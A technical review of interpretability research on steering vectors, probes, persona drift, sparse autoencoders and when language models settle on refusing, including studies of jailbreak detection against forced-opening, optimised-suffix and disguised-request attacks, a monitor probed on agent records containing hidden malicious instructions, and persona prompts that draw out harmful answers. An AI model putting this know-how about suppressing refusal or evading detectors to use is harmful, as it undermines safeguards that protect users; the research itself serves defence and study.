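A steering vector can work on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now over a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions, subtracted the activation for the unwanted answer from the activation for the wanted one, and averaged the differences to get the steering vector. Braun then tested whether adding this vector on 500 new questions made the wanted answer more likely relative to the other.

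Across seven styles of training prompt, between 29 and 43 per cent of answers moved the wrong way. The figure for individual behaviours ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. Two geometric measurements predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer.

The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. If the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel out, and their average, the steering vector, is short. If the differences all have the same length, the agreement equals the steering vector's length divided by theirs. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. For the hardest, it was more than four times as long, so the agreement was below 0.25.

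The second is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector. Braun projected them onto it and calculated

d′ = |m_+ − m_−| / √((v_+ + v_−)/2),

where m_+ and m_− are the means of the two groups and v_+ and v_− their variances. When d′ is small the groups overlap, and adding the same vector to every activation moves some too far and others not far enough.

Other linear classifiers separated the two answers cleanly, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weak evidence, because Braun tested the classifiers on the activations used to fit them, and a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. Changing the prompt style produced different vectors, with similarities as low as 0.07, but no style was clearly best and the same behaviours tended to remain hard to steer.

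Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too simple an intervention for some behaviours. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model, and Braun did not show that a more flexible intervention would succeed where the vectors failed. Sometimes a more flexible intervention would fail too. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failure involved prompts whose activations pointed away from the steering direction, which accounted for 30 to 90 per cent of failures depending on the model family. The paper's explanation is that the model does not represent the relevant concept for these prompts. In another 10 to 27 per cent of failures, the model was highly sensitive to small changes in the activation, and steering had almost no useful effect.

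### Features that lie on a curve

The days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, show how a constant vector can fail on a perfectly orderly feature. Number the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35). That point is outside the circle and closest to Thursday, so the vector moves Friday back instead of forward to Saturday.

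The seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero, so a difference in means for "one day later", taken over all the days, would also be zero, and directional agreement would be as low as possible. A rotation by a seventh of a turn, however, maps each day to the next. It needs two dimensions and no information about the past. Refusal is a much less orderly concept than the days of the week, and none of the refusal experiments above shows that it lies on a curve.

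### Signs of a missing dimension and of missing history

Each of these failures occurs in response to a single prompt, and most occur at a fixed layer and token. If a direction fails at one position when only the kind of request changes, the natural next step is to add directions at that position or fit a curved boundary. The researcher should test the new readout on new prompts, because extra dimensions improve the fit to the prompts used to find them. If the new readout predicts refusal well across the different kinds of request, a dynamical model is unnecessary.

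An explanation that includes time is better when the conversation's history contains useful information that the present activation lacks. A researcher could test this by training one flexible classifier on the activation at the end of turn five, and another on that activation plus those from earlier turns. If the second better predicts refusals at turn six in new conversations, the activation at turn five is not a complete state. Time also matters if a direction works at turn one but fails at turn ten, and a new direction computed at turn ten works. In that case the direction has changed with context, and adding dimensions at turn one may not fix the failure.

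An unmeasured dimension can easily be mistaken for memory. Two conversations with the same refusal readout at turn five can still differ in their harm readout, and the same message at turn six could lead to a refusal in one and an answer in the other. A second dot product at turn five, with the harm direction, would distinguish them without any reference to earlier turns. So a researcher who tests for memory with matched pairs of conversations has to match them on harm as well as refusal, and ideally on every other static readout that helps predict the answer.

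## Checking whether a direction keeps its meaning through a conversation

A refusal direction computed from single prompts may not mean the same thing at turn ten of a conversation. Neuroscientists check for such changes with a cross-temporal test: they train a probe at one time and test it at every other time. King and Dehaene (2014) describe the method for brain recordings in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, and it carries over to conversations with little change.

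### Reading the matrix

For a ten-turn conversation, a researcher trains ten probes, one on the activations from each turn, and tests each probe at all ten turns on new examples. The results fill a square matrix with a row for each training turn and a column for each testing turn. King and Dehaene favour the area under the curve (AUC) as the measure, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means perfect separation in the wrong order. Accuracy can mislead because, if all the activations shift the same way between turns, a probe may put every example in one class even though it still ranks them correctly.

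Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 0) at turn 1 and false ones have (−1, 0). At turn 5 they have (0, 1) and (0, −1), and at turn 10 they have (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The three probes are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with these AUCs:

| | Tested at turn 1 | Tested at turn 5 | Tested at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at turn 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trained at turn 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
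| Trained at turn 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every probe scores perfectly on its own turn, so the diagonal alone can't show whether the direction changes. If one direction had worked throughout, every entry in the matrix would be 1. High scores confined to a narrow diagonal mean that the model uses a different code at each time, as at turns 1 and 5. A score below 0.5 means that the sign has reversed, so the direction still separates the two classes but in the opposite order, as between turns 1 and 10.

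All three patterns occur in brains. In one experiment that King and Dehaene describe, probes could detect an unexpected sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each probe worked only briefly, which produced a diagonal. The later response to a rare melody produced a square block. In another experiment, a probe trained when an image appeared scored below chance when the image disappeared. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* measures such patterns by comparing how long the average probe stays above chance with how long the diagonal does. A single weak cell proves little, because a probe trained on a clear signal often transfers to noisy data better than one trained on noisy data transfers to a clear signal.

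### Facts that change sides

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) in effect computed one row of this matrix for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They trained a factuality probe outside any long conversation and tested it at successive turns of several conversations. They used yes-or-no questions, for about half of which "yes" was correct. They appended each question to the conversation twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. This let them use the probe to score even answers that the model would not have given.

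If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the correct answer, a⁻ is the incorrect one, and the sum runs over all the questions. A question whose correct answer scores 2 and whose incorrect answer scores −1 contributes 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it contributes −2. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative margin means a sign reversal.

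Lampinen and colleagues first tested a three-turn prompt that introduced "opposite day" and gave two examples of false answers. The margin for general science questions fell and then became negative, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. This might only mean that the probe had learned to detect the expected answer, which is normally also the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by what was true. The new probe had to separate true from false answers whether or not the model was supposed to give false ones.

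This stricter probe still reversed in longer conversations. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. The other was a role play about chakras, in which the model's lines describe their spiritual power and end with the model calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, and simply processed them as if it had. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The model's own answers changed in the same way:

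| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues then repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation, with small changes, and let Gemma write its own replies. The margin reversed again, so the effect does not depend on using replies written by someone else. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker after the first few turns. In the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back but left it below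 zero.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations. The margin barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little, perhaps because it is worse at using context. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so there was no baseline for the harder test.

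Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role play. On this view, the representations adapt to the part the model is playing, and its knowledge or "beliefs" need not have changed in any deeper way. The argument between two copies fits this interpretation well because the margin changes with the speaker. The weak effect of stories also fits, since writing a story about a conscious model is different from speaking as one.

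At the end of the chakra conversation, the same probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, which makes it less clear that the direction itself changed meaning. The direction may have meant something like "correct according to the current role" throughout, while statements about chakras moved from one side to the other. A character who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum. A probe used as a lie detector would fail either way, but the repair would differ, because no new direction is needed if the old one still works and only its interpretation has changed.

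A steering experiment gives some evidence that the effect of a direction can change. Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe on the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". Steering along this probe's direction made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras, although it worked normally after the consciousness conversation. This reversal is hard to explain if statements move along a stable axis. However, the second probe's direction comes from a different token, so the experiment does not test whether the factuality direction affects the model's answers.

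Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that they studied few conversations and few concepts, that asking the test question may change the model's role, and that they do not know the mechanism. Filling in the missing rows of the matrix would help to interpret the results. If a probe trained on general facts at the last turn pointed the same way as the original probe, the axis would be stable and only the topic's position on it would have moved.

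### A fixed axis that measures drift

If a model's role determines how to interpret other readouts, it would be useful to measure the role directly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that does this reasonably well in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and asked every character the same 240 questions. To get the axis, they took the model's average activation during its ordinary behaviour and subtracted the average over the characters it fully adopted. A high value means the model is acting as its usual assistant.

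They then followed this one coordinate through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains. The models stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, and drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on AI consciousness. The pattern held in all three models and with all three simulated users.

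Position on the axis is only moderately related to harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The first turn's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value. Roles near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further from that end, the rate depended on the role. For example, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel at a similar distance.

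The axis also works as a control. *Activation capping* changes an activation h only if its projection on the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

If v has length one and τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 2 moves up by 3, and one with a projection of 7 doesn't change. Capping at several layers reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that use a persona to elicit harm, with no loss on four tests of ability. That figure comes from short exchanges, and the evidence for long conversations is case studies. Lu and colleagues showed that a fixed axis remains useful as a conversation drifts, but they did not train a separate axis at each turn, so they have not shown that its meaning stays constant.

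One result from Lu and colleagues suggests that drift is less of a dynamical process than it sounds, because little carries over from turn to turn. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position at the next reply, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

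These figures are consistent with a system that has no memory, but they don't prove it. Suppose the latest message explains 65 per cent of the variance in position, nothing else carries over, and the contributions of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5. The latest message would then explain about 12 per cent of the variance in the change, close to the observed figure. A direct test would be to add the previous position as a predictor and check whether this improves predictions on new conversations. Even if the model's position has no memory, the conversation as a whole could have dynamics, because each reply influences the user's next message.

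### When evidence accumulates

A steadily changing context can also produce sudden changes in behaviour while a direction keeps the same effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. They treated the examples as evidence and applied Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds of a belief are its prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Steering adds a further term:

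log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the steering strength, b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples, and a and γ convert steering and examples into log-odds. The exponent 1 − α allows each new example to count for less than the last.

With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model becomes more likely than not to adopt the persona after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this threshold to 4 examples. The steering adds the same amount to the log-odds in every context, but its effect on the probability varies. It raises the probability from 5 to 27 per cent after one example, and from 27 to 73 per cent after nine. The log-odds are a simple sum with no term that pulls the state back, so the formula has no attractors. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might still think that the direction had become more powerful, or that the model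 had reached a tipping point between two attractors.

The formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit with a correlation of 0.98, and the points at which the persona became more likely than not, also based on average behaviour, with a correlation of 0.97. It fitted individual answers less well. The relation did not hold when the steering was very strong, and steering had no clear effect in some other models. Every example supported the same persona, so Bigelow and colleagues did not test what happens when later examples go against it.

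In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving Llama 3.2 a list of 1,000 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, then switching the mean to 700. The model's probabilities for the next number show its estimate of the distribution. The predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An ideal observer that assumed the distribution never changed would adapt much more slowly. After 1,000 numbers from each distribution, it would still predict a mean of 500, with a standard deviation of about 224.

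The activations for different means lie along a curve, which Sarfati and colleagues call a belief manifold. Probes trained to distinguish two neighbouring means worked only for nearby values. Steering in a straight line from the average activation for a mean of 300 towards that for 700 produced predictions centred on 500 but spread too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. This is the same static problem as in the days-of-the-week example, because the right direction depends on the model's present belief and not on how the model arrived at it.

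One result does suggest that history matters. When the distribution switched back and forth repeatedly, the model adapted faster to later switches and took a more direct path. The model could therefore respond differently to the same new numbers even when the inferred mean and spread were the same, so the mean and spread are not a complete state. The full activation might still be one, if it also records how changeable the list has been. Sarfati and colleagues call the two settled conditions attractors, but new numbers from the same distribution kept arriving throughout, so the experiment does not show that the model would return to either condition without them.

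Ordinary text produces similar paths. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* traces the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along a surface of emotions as the model reads a story sentence by sentence. The paper describes where the activations go but does not fit a rule for predicting the next step.

### Features that last for more than one token

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question for thousands of directions at once, because they give each feature one direction for every token. They also make a less obvious assumption about time. If z_t is the list of feature strengths at token t and D holds the features' directions, training minimises

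Σ_t [‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t)],

where R is a penalty for using many features. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, treat the penalty as a statement about which feature strengths are probable before seeing the activation. A sum of separate penalties then becomes a product of separate probabilities, which is what independence means. Under this assumption, a feature for legal language is no more likely to be active just after a token where it was active than anywhere else. The number of active features should also follow the same distribution early and late in a text.

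Real activations don't behave like this. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text, and that the activations from the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at the current one. A sparse autoencoder can still find features that persist despite this assumption, but training doesn't favour them.

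Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts,

x_t = x_p,t + x_n,t.

The predictable part x_p,t is a weighted combination of features from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes the novel part x_n,t that remains. When trained on Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard sparse autoencoders. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event and much less similar across events, while standard features mostly followed individual words. The method uses the current activation to choose the weights on earlier ones, so the predictable part is not a forecast, despite its name. The method still assumes that the novel parts are independent over time, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

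Another approach is to ask for persistence directly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserved a fifth of the features for high-level content and trained them to stay similar from one token to the next. These features captured topics better than standard ones, but the researchers had to decide in advance how many should be slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that choice by learning a separate rate of decay for each feature:

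h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t),

where a_j(t) is feature j's new activation and h_j(t) is its running state. With λ_j = 0.5, half of the state remains after one token without new activation. With λ_j = 0.99, half remains after 69.

Most features in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B were fast, and a few were slow. The fast features often responded to particular words or parts of words. The slowest followed the subject of the text, and a probe that used them identified the subject almost as well as one that used features chosen using subject labels.

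Luo and colleagues also ran one row of a cross-temporal test. They had Gemma 2 2B act as a monitor and read records of an AI agent that had seen hidden malicious instructions but had not carried them out. At the end of the untrusted text, they trained probes to detect the instructions, then tested them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features and on standard sparse autoencoder features did best at the start but fell towards chance, while probes on slow features kept a clearer signal. Steering along the slow features' directions also had the largest and most consistent effect on the monitor's judgement. A cross-temporal test can therefore fail for one set of features and succeed for another in the same activations.

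The equation for h_j is a dynamical rule, but it describes the sparse autoencoder, not the language model. It averages each feature over recent tokens, and a feature can stay high simply because the text stays on the same subject. Luo and colleagues found that features persisted for less time in text made by joining unrelated sentences, so part of the persistence comes from the continuity of the text.

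### A readout that depends on context, or a rule

The simplest repair for a direction that changes its meaning is to let the readout depend on context:

y_t = w(c_t)·x_t,

where c_t is a short summary of the context, such as the model's position on the Assistant Axis. For the chakra conversation, two factuality probes might be enough, one for the ordinary assistant and one for the character, with a threshold on the axis to choose between them. No study above tried this. The summary has to be short, because if c_t could be the whole conversation, some readout of this form would fit any result.

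A dynamical model is worth fitting only if it forecasts better than the new messages alone. The swings in the two-sided argument don't need one, since knowing who is speaking is enough to predict them. The incomplete recovery after the model criticises its earlier replies is more promising, but the chakra conversation is still in the text the model reads, and that text could explain the result without a dynamical rule. Faster adaptation after repeated switches is the best candidate here, because it involves how the model responds to new input as well as what it currently believes.

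None of these studies tested a refusal direction in this way, but a researcher could adapt the method. At every turn of each conversation, the researcher would cut the conversation off, append the same harmful and harmless requests, and compute a difference in means. Some requests should concern the topic of the conversation and others should not. If only the related requests move along the original direction, the model's treatment of that topic has changed and the researcher can keep the direction. If the original direction fails on both kinds of request while newly computed ones succeed, the direction has to depend on context. The researcher should also repeat the addition and ablation tests at each turn, because the chakra experiment shows that the effect of a push can reverse partway through a conversation.

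## Locating refusal within a prompt and a reasoning trace

Researchers have used two methods to study when a model comes to refuse within a single turn. They copy activations from one prompt into another to find where refusal can start, and they restart a model partway through its reasoning to find out whether the outcome can still change. Comparing a direction across turns doesn't show when refusal arises within a turn, and neither can adding or ablating the direction at every token.

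### Copying activations between two prompts

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used the first method, which they call causal tracing. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one key word, such as "bomb" and "cake" in a question about how to make something. They ran the harmful prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran the harmless prompt and replaced the activation at one token and layer with the saved one:

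h_t(l) in the harmless run ← h_t(l) from the harmful run.

If the model now refuses to explain how to make a cake, the copied activation was enough to cause refusal.

In practice they replaced three consecutive layers at a time. If only one layer is replaced, attention in the next layer can bring back information about the cake, and replacing three delays this. They first measured how likely the model was to say "I'm sorry", but some copied activations made it say "I'm" and continue with "happy", so they also checked which replacements produced a full refusal. The tokens before the key word serve as a control. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so these have identical activations in both prompts, and copying those activations changes nothing.

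Hu and colleagues began with one pair in Qwen2.5-3B, then combined 40 pairs by aligning them at the harmful word. Copying the harmful word's activation caused refusal even in early layers, but an early activation contains little more than the word itself, so this is much like changing "cake" back to "bomb". The next token is more informative. Copying its activation did nothing in early layers but had the strongest effect of all in the middle layers. At later tokens, the effect weakened and shifted to deeper layers, recovering only partly at the last token.

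A follow-up with 160 pairs gave similar results. In Llama 3.2 3B, copying the token after the harmful word caused refusal in more than 60 per cent of cases at the best layers, compared with about 30 per cent for the last token. When Hu and colleagues copied six tokens at once, the window ending at the last token did slightly better than the earlier window, but the prompts were so short that it also included tokens near the harmful word.

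The three-layer window may make the location look sharper than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested the same technique on factual recall. Replacing several layers together typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, and tended to amplify weak localisation.

The comparison between positions is also uneven. An activation copied into the middle of the prompt can affect every later token. One copied into the last token can affect only the answer, and the model still attends to "cake" earlier in the prompt as it writes that answer. A weak effect at the last token therefore doesn't show that the refusal signal there is weak when the whole prompt is harmful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence concerns what is sufficient for refusal. To test what is necessary, a researcher could copy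 activations from the harmless prompt into the harmful one and see where this stops the refusal.

It is also unclear whether the signal after the harmful word is refusal. Copying a whole activation transfers everything the model has computed at that token, including any signal that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and a copied harm signal could lead later layers to compute a refusal that was not in the copied activation.

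*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) supports this reading with a small experiment that converts a medical model's internal signals into text. In 14 cases where the model refused an unsafe request, refusal language appeared in only 5 while it was reading the request, but in all 14 once it began to answer. In six other cases, the same safety concerns appeared and the model then complied. The model can evidently recognise harm early and still either refuse or comply.

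Predictions of refusal words also appear late in the model's layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) converted the activations at each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers into word predictions for 17 refusals. "Sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22, in 14 of the refusals, and was the top prediction in all 17 by layer 23. According to the paper, this does not identify a causal decision point, because a word can become the top prediction well after the computation that made it likely.

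### What a detector gains by searching every position

Attention also makes early signals useful for detecting attacks. An attacker can change the model's answer by adding text after a harmful request, but that text can't affect the activations already computed for the request. A monitor that reads only the last token's activations may miss a signal that is still present at earlier tokens.

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO to exploit this. It applies small learned filters to the activations of every token across a band of middle layers. Each filter covers three adjacent layers and two, three or five adjacent tokens. SALO keeps each filter's highest response anywhere in the prompt and combines these maxima into one score. Hu and colleagues trained it on about 5,500 prompts, with known attacks removed. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless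 prompts in XSTest, a test set with many harmless questions that sound harmful.

The table shows what percentage of plain harmful requests and of three kinds of attack SALO and a linear probe each detected. The attacks force the opening words of the answer, add an optimised suffix to the request, or disguise the request in fluent text.

| Model | Method | Plain request | Forced opening | Optimised suffix | Disguised request |
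|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |

SALO did better on most attacks, and much better on Mistral. (The paper's text describes a margin of up to 75 per cent on Mistral's optimised suffixes, but the figures in its table differ by 25.5 points.)

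Hu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence for a "refusal trajectory", but two simplified versions of SALO suggest a plainer explanation. The first replaced the wide filters with filters that examine one token at one layer. On Llama it still detected 80.0 per cent of the optimised suffixes, which preserves 15.8 of the full version's 21.2-point advantage over the linear probe. This version can't represent movement. If x_1 to x_T are the activations at one layer, each filter w contributes

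max(w·x_1, w·x_2, …, w·x_T),

apart from a constant and a cut-off at zero. Shuffling the activations would leave this number unchanged.

The wide filters, which use the order of neighbouring tokens and layers, add the remaining 5.4 points. Choosing different layers has at least as large an effect. With layers 3 to 12 instead of 5 to 15, the full SALO detected only 79.8 per cent of the same attacks.

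The second simplified version kept the wide filters but averaged their responses over all positions. Detection of disguised requests on Llama fell from 100 per cent to zero, probably because a strong response at a few tokens disappears in the average of a long prompt. But this version still detected 75.4 per cent of optimised suffixes, 11.2 points more than the linear probe, so searching for the maximum can't fully explain the gain either. SALO has up to 20 million parameters and the probe has fewer than a million, so some of the gain may come from using a larger classifier.

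Comparisons with a fixed refusal direction are harder to interpret. On Llama, a difference in means read at the last token detected 0.4 per cent of the optimised suffixes, but it also detected only 13.3 per cent of plain harmful requests, compared with 93.4 per cent for the linear probe. Because it misses most harmful requests even without an attack, its low detection rate on the suffixes can't show much about what the attack did to the last token.

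SALO still needs to be compared with a linear probe trained using its highest score across all tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes such a probe, which applies the same vector to every token and takes the highest score, as well as a version that first averages the scores over a short window. Training the probe this way matters because a direction fitted at the last token may give misleading scores at other tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and then took the maximum score over all tokens. This did worse than using the last token's score alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUC. If a probe trained on the maximum score matched SALO, one fixed direction and a maximum over tokens would be enough for this task.

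### Restarting a model partway through its reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so refusal has more time to develop. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) first tested whether the reasoning affects the outcome. They generated five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers for each trace. A second model scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the outcome is fixed before the reasoning starts, scores should vary as much within one trace as across all five traces for the same prompt. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores.

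| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers that share a trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall would occur even if the traces made no difference, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. If one answer in 25 scored 1 by chance and the rest scored 0, the overall standard deviation would be about 0.2, but the average within traces would be below 0.1. The fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to be explained this way. Individual prompts also give convincing evidence that the trace matters. For one prompt, Yamaguchi and colleagues took five traces from the distilled Llama model and generated ten answers from each. Three traces always led to refusal and the other two always led to full compliance.

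One way to find where in a trace the outcome is settled is to cut the trace after each sentence and have the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times from each cut. If the scores for the ten completions vary widely, the outcome is still open at that sentence, and if they agree, the text so far has settled it. Unlike a probe, this method needs no assumption about how the model represents refusal.

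In the distilled Llama model, the spread fell sharply near the start, often after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the whole trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 32 prompts for each of the two models, all chosen because different traces led to opposite outcomes. The spread therefore had to start high and end near zero, and only its path between those points is a finding. Most prompts may have a settled outcome before the reasoning begins. The two models also differ in size and training, so the cause of the contrast is unclear.

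In the distilled model, small differences in the opening sentence were enough to settle the outcome. For one request about fraud, an opening that presented the question as someone else's gave an average score of 0.00 over 15 completions, while a very similar opening that presented it as the model's own gave 0.98. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the distilled Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned these associations from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

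Any state that predicts refusal must therefore include the written text. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues likewise found that reasoning written under steering still influenced the answer after steering stopped.

### A refusal score that drops at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, followed activations through the reasoning instead. They trained a probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, using only the last layer's activation at the final token. Its validation accuracy was over 95 per cent. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning:

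p_t = σ(w·h_t + b),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. They call p_t the refusal score.

In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose as the model worked on a harmful request, then levelled off at about the same value as in well-aligned models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed template that closes the reasoning just before the answer. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which are better aligned, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose. The drop was larger in deeper layers. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

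A few attention heads lowered the score at the closing tokens. Switching some of them off reduced harmful answers to below 10 per cent, so the drop in score has some connection with behaviour. The size of the drop can also be used to select training examples. The two smaller distilled DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to 32.0 and 31.2 per cent of JailbreakBench requests. Further training on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced these rates to 5.0 and 3.0 per cent, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 per cent after training on the full set of 40,000.

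The "refusal score" may partly measure whether a topic is harmful, because the probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its ordinary answers from general conversation. A high score during the reasoning would then mean that the model still represents the request as harmful, whether or not it goes on to refuse. The closing template may also shift all activations, lowering the score without changing how well they separate refusal from compliance. Training a separate probe at each position, as in a cross-temporal test, would help distinguish a lost signal from one that has moved to another direction.

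### The time course depends on the direction

With a different readout, the drop appears at the start of the reasoning rather than the end. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied some of the same distilled models. They found refusal directions in ordinary chat models from the same families and averaged the projections onto them over all layers. On harmful prompts, this average fell sharply at the first token the reasoning model wrote. In the distilled Llama model, it also fell there on harmless prompts. The reasoning usually starts with a word such as "Okay" whether or not the model later refuses, so some of the fall may come from the switch from reading the prompt to writing.

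The two results need not conflict. Suppose the activation is (2, 2) at the end of the prompt, (0, 2) from the first written token until late in the reasoning, and (0, 0) at the end of the reasoning. Projecting these onto the direction (1, 0) gives 2, 0 and 0, so the value drops when the reasoning starts. Projecting them onto (0, 1) gives 2, 2 and 0, so the value drops at the end. Both projections describe the same path correctly, but neither shows when the model settled on its answer.

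Resampling can help choose between these explanations because it measures outcomes directly. In the distilled Llama model, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome on the 32 selected prompts. If the same is true of Yin and colleagues' prompts, the late drop reflects an outcome the earlier text had already made likely. A researcher could check this by measuring the refusal score and resampling from the same prefixes.

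An intervention at the first written token also had a lasting effect. *First Token Matters* added the refusal directions only there, which reduced harmful answers on the StrongREJECT test from 37.4 to 7.4 per cent in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2 to 15.0 per cent in the distilled Qwen model. This comes close to testing whether the effect persists without further steering, which steering at every token can't test. But forcing the first word to be "Safety" had a similar effect, with rates of 4.5 and 20.1 per cent respectively. The effect may therefore last because the model still attends to the changed opening when it writes later tokens, without any separate, self-sustaining refusal mode.

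### From a time course to a rule

Measuring activations along a fixed direction at every token gives a series of values, but a dynamical explanation would also need a rule that predicts the next values.

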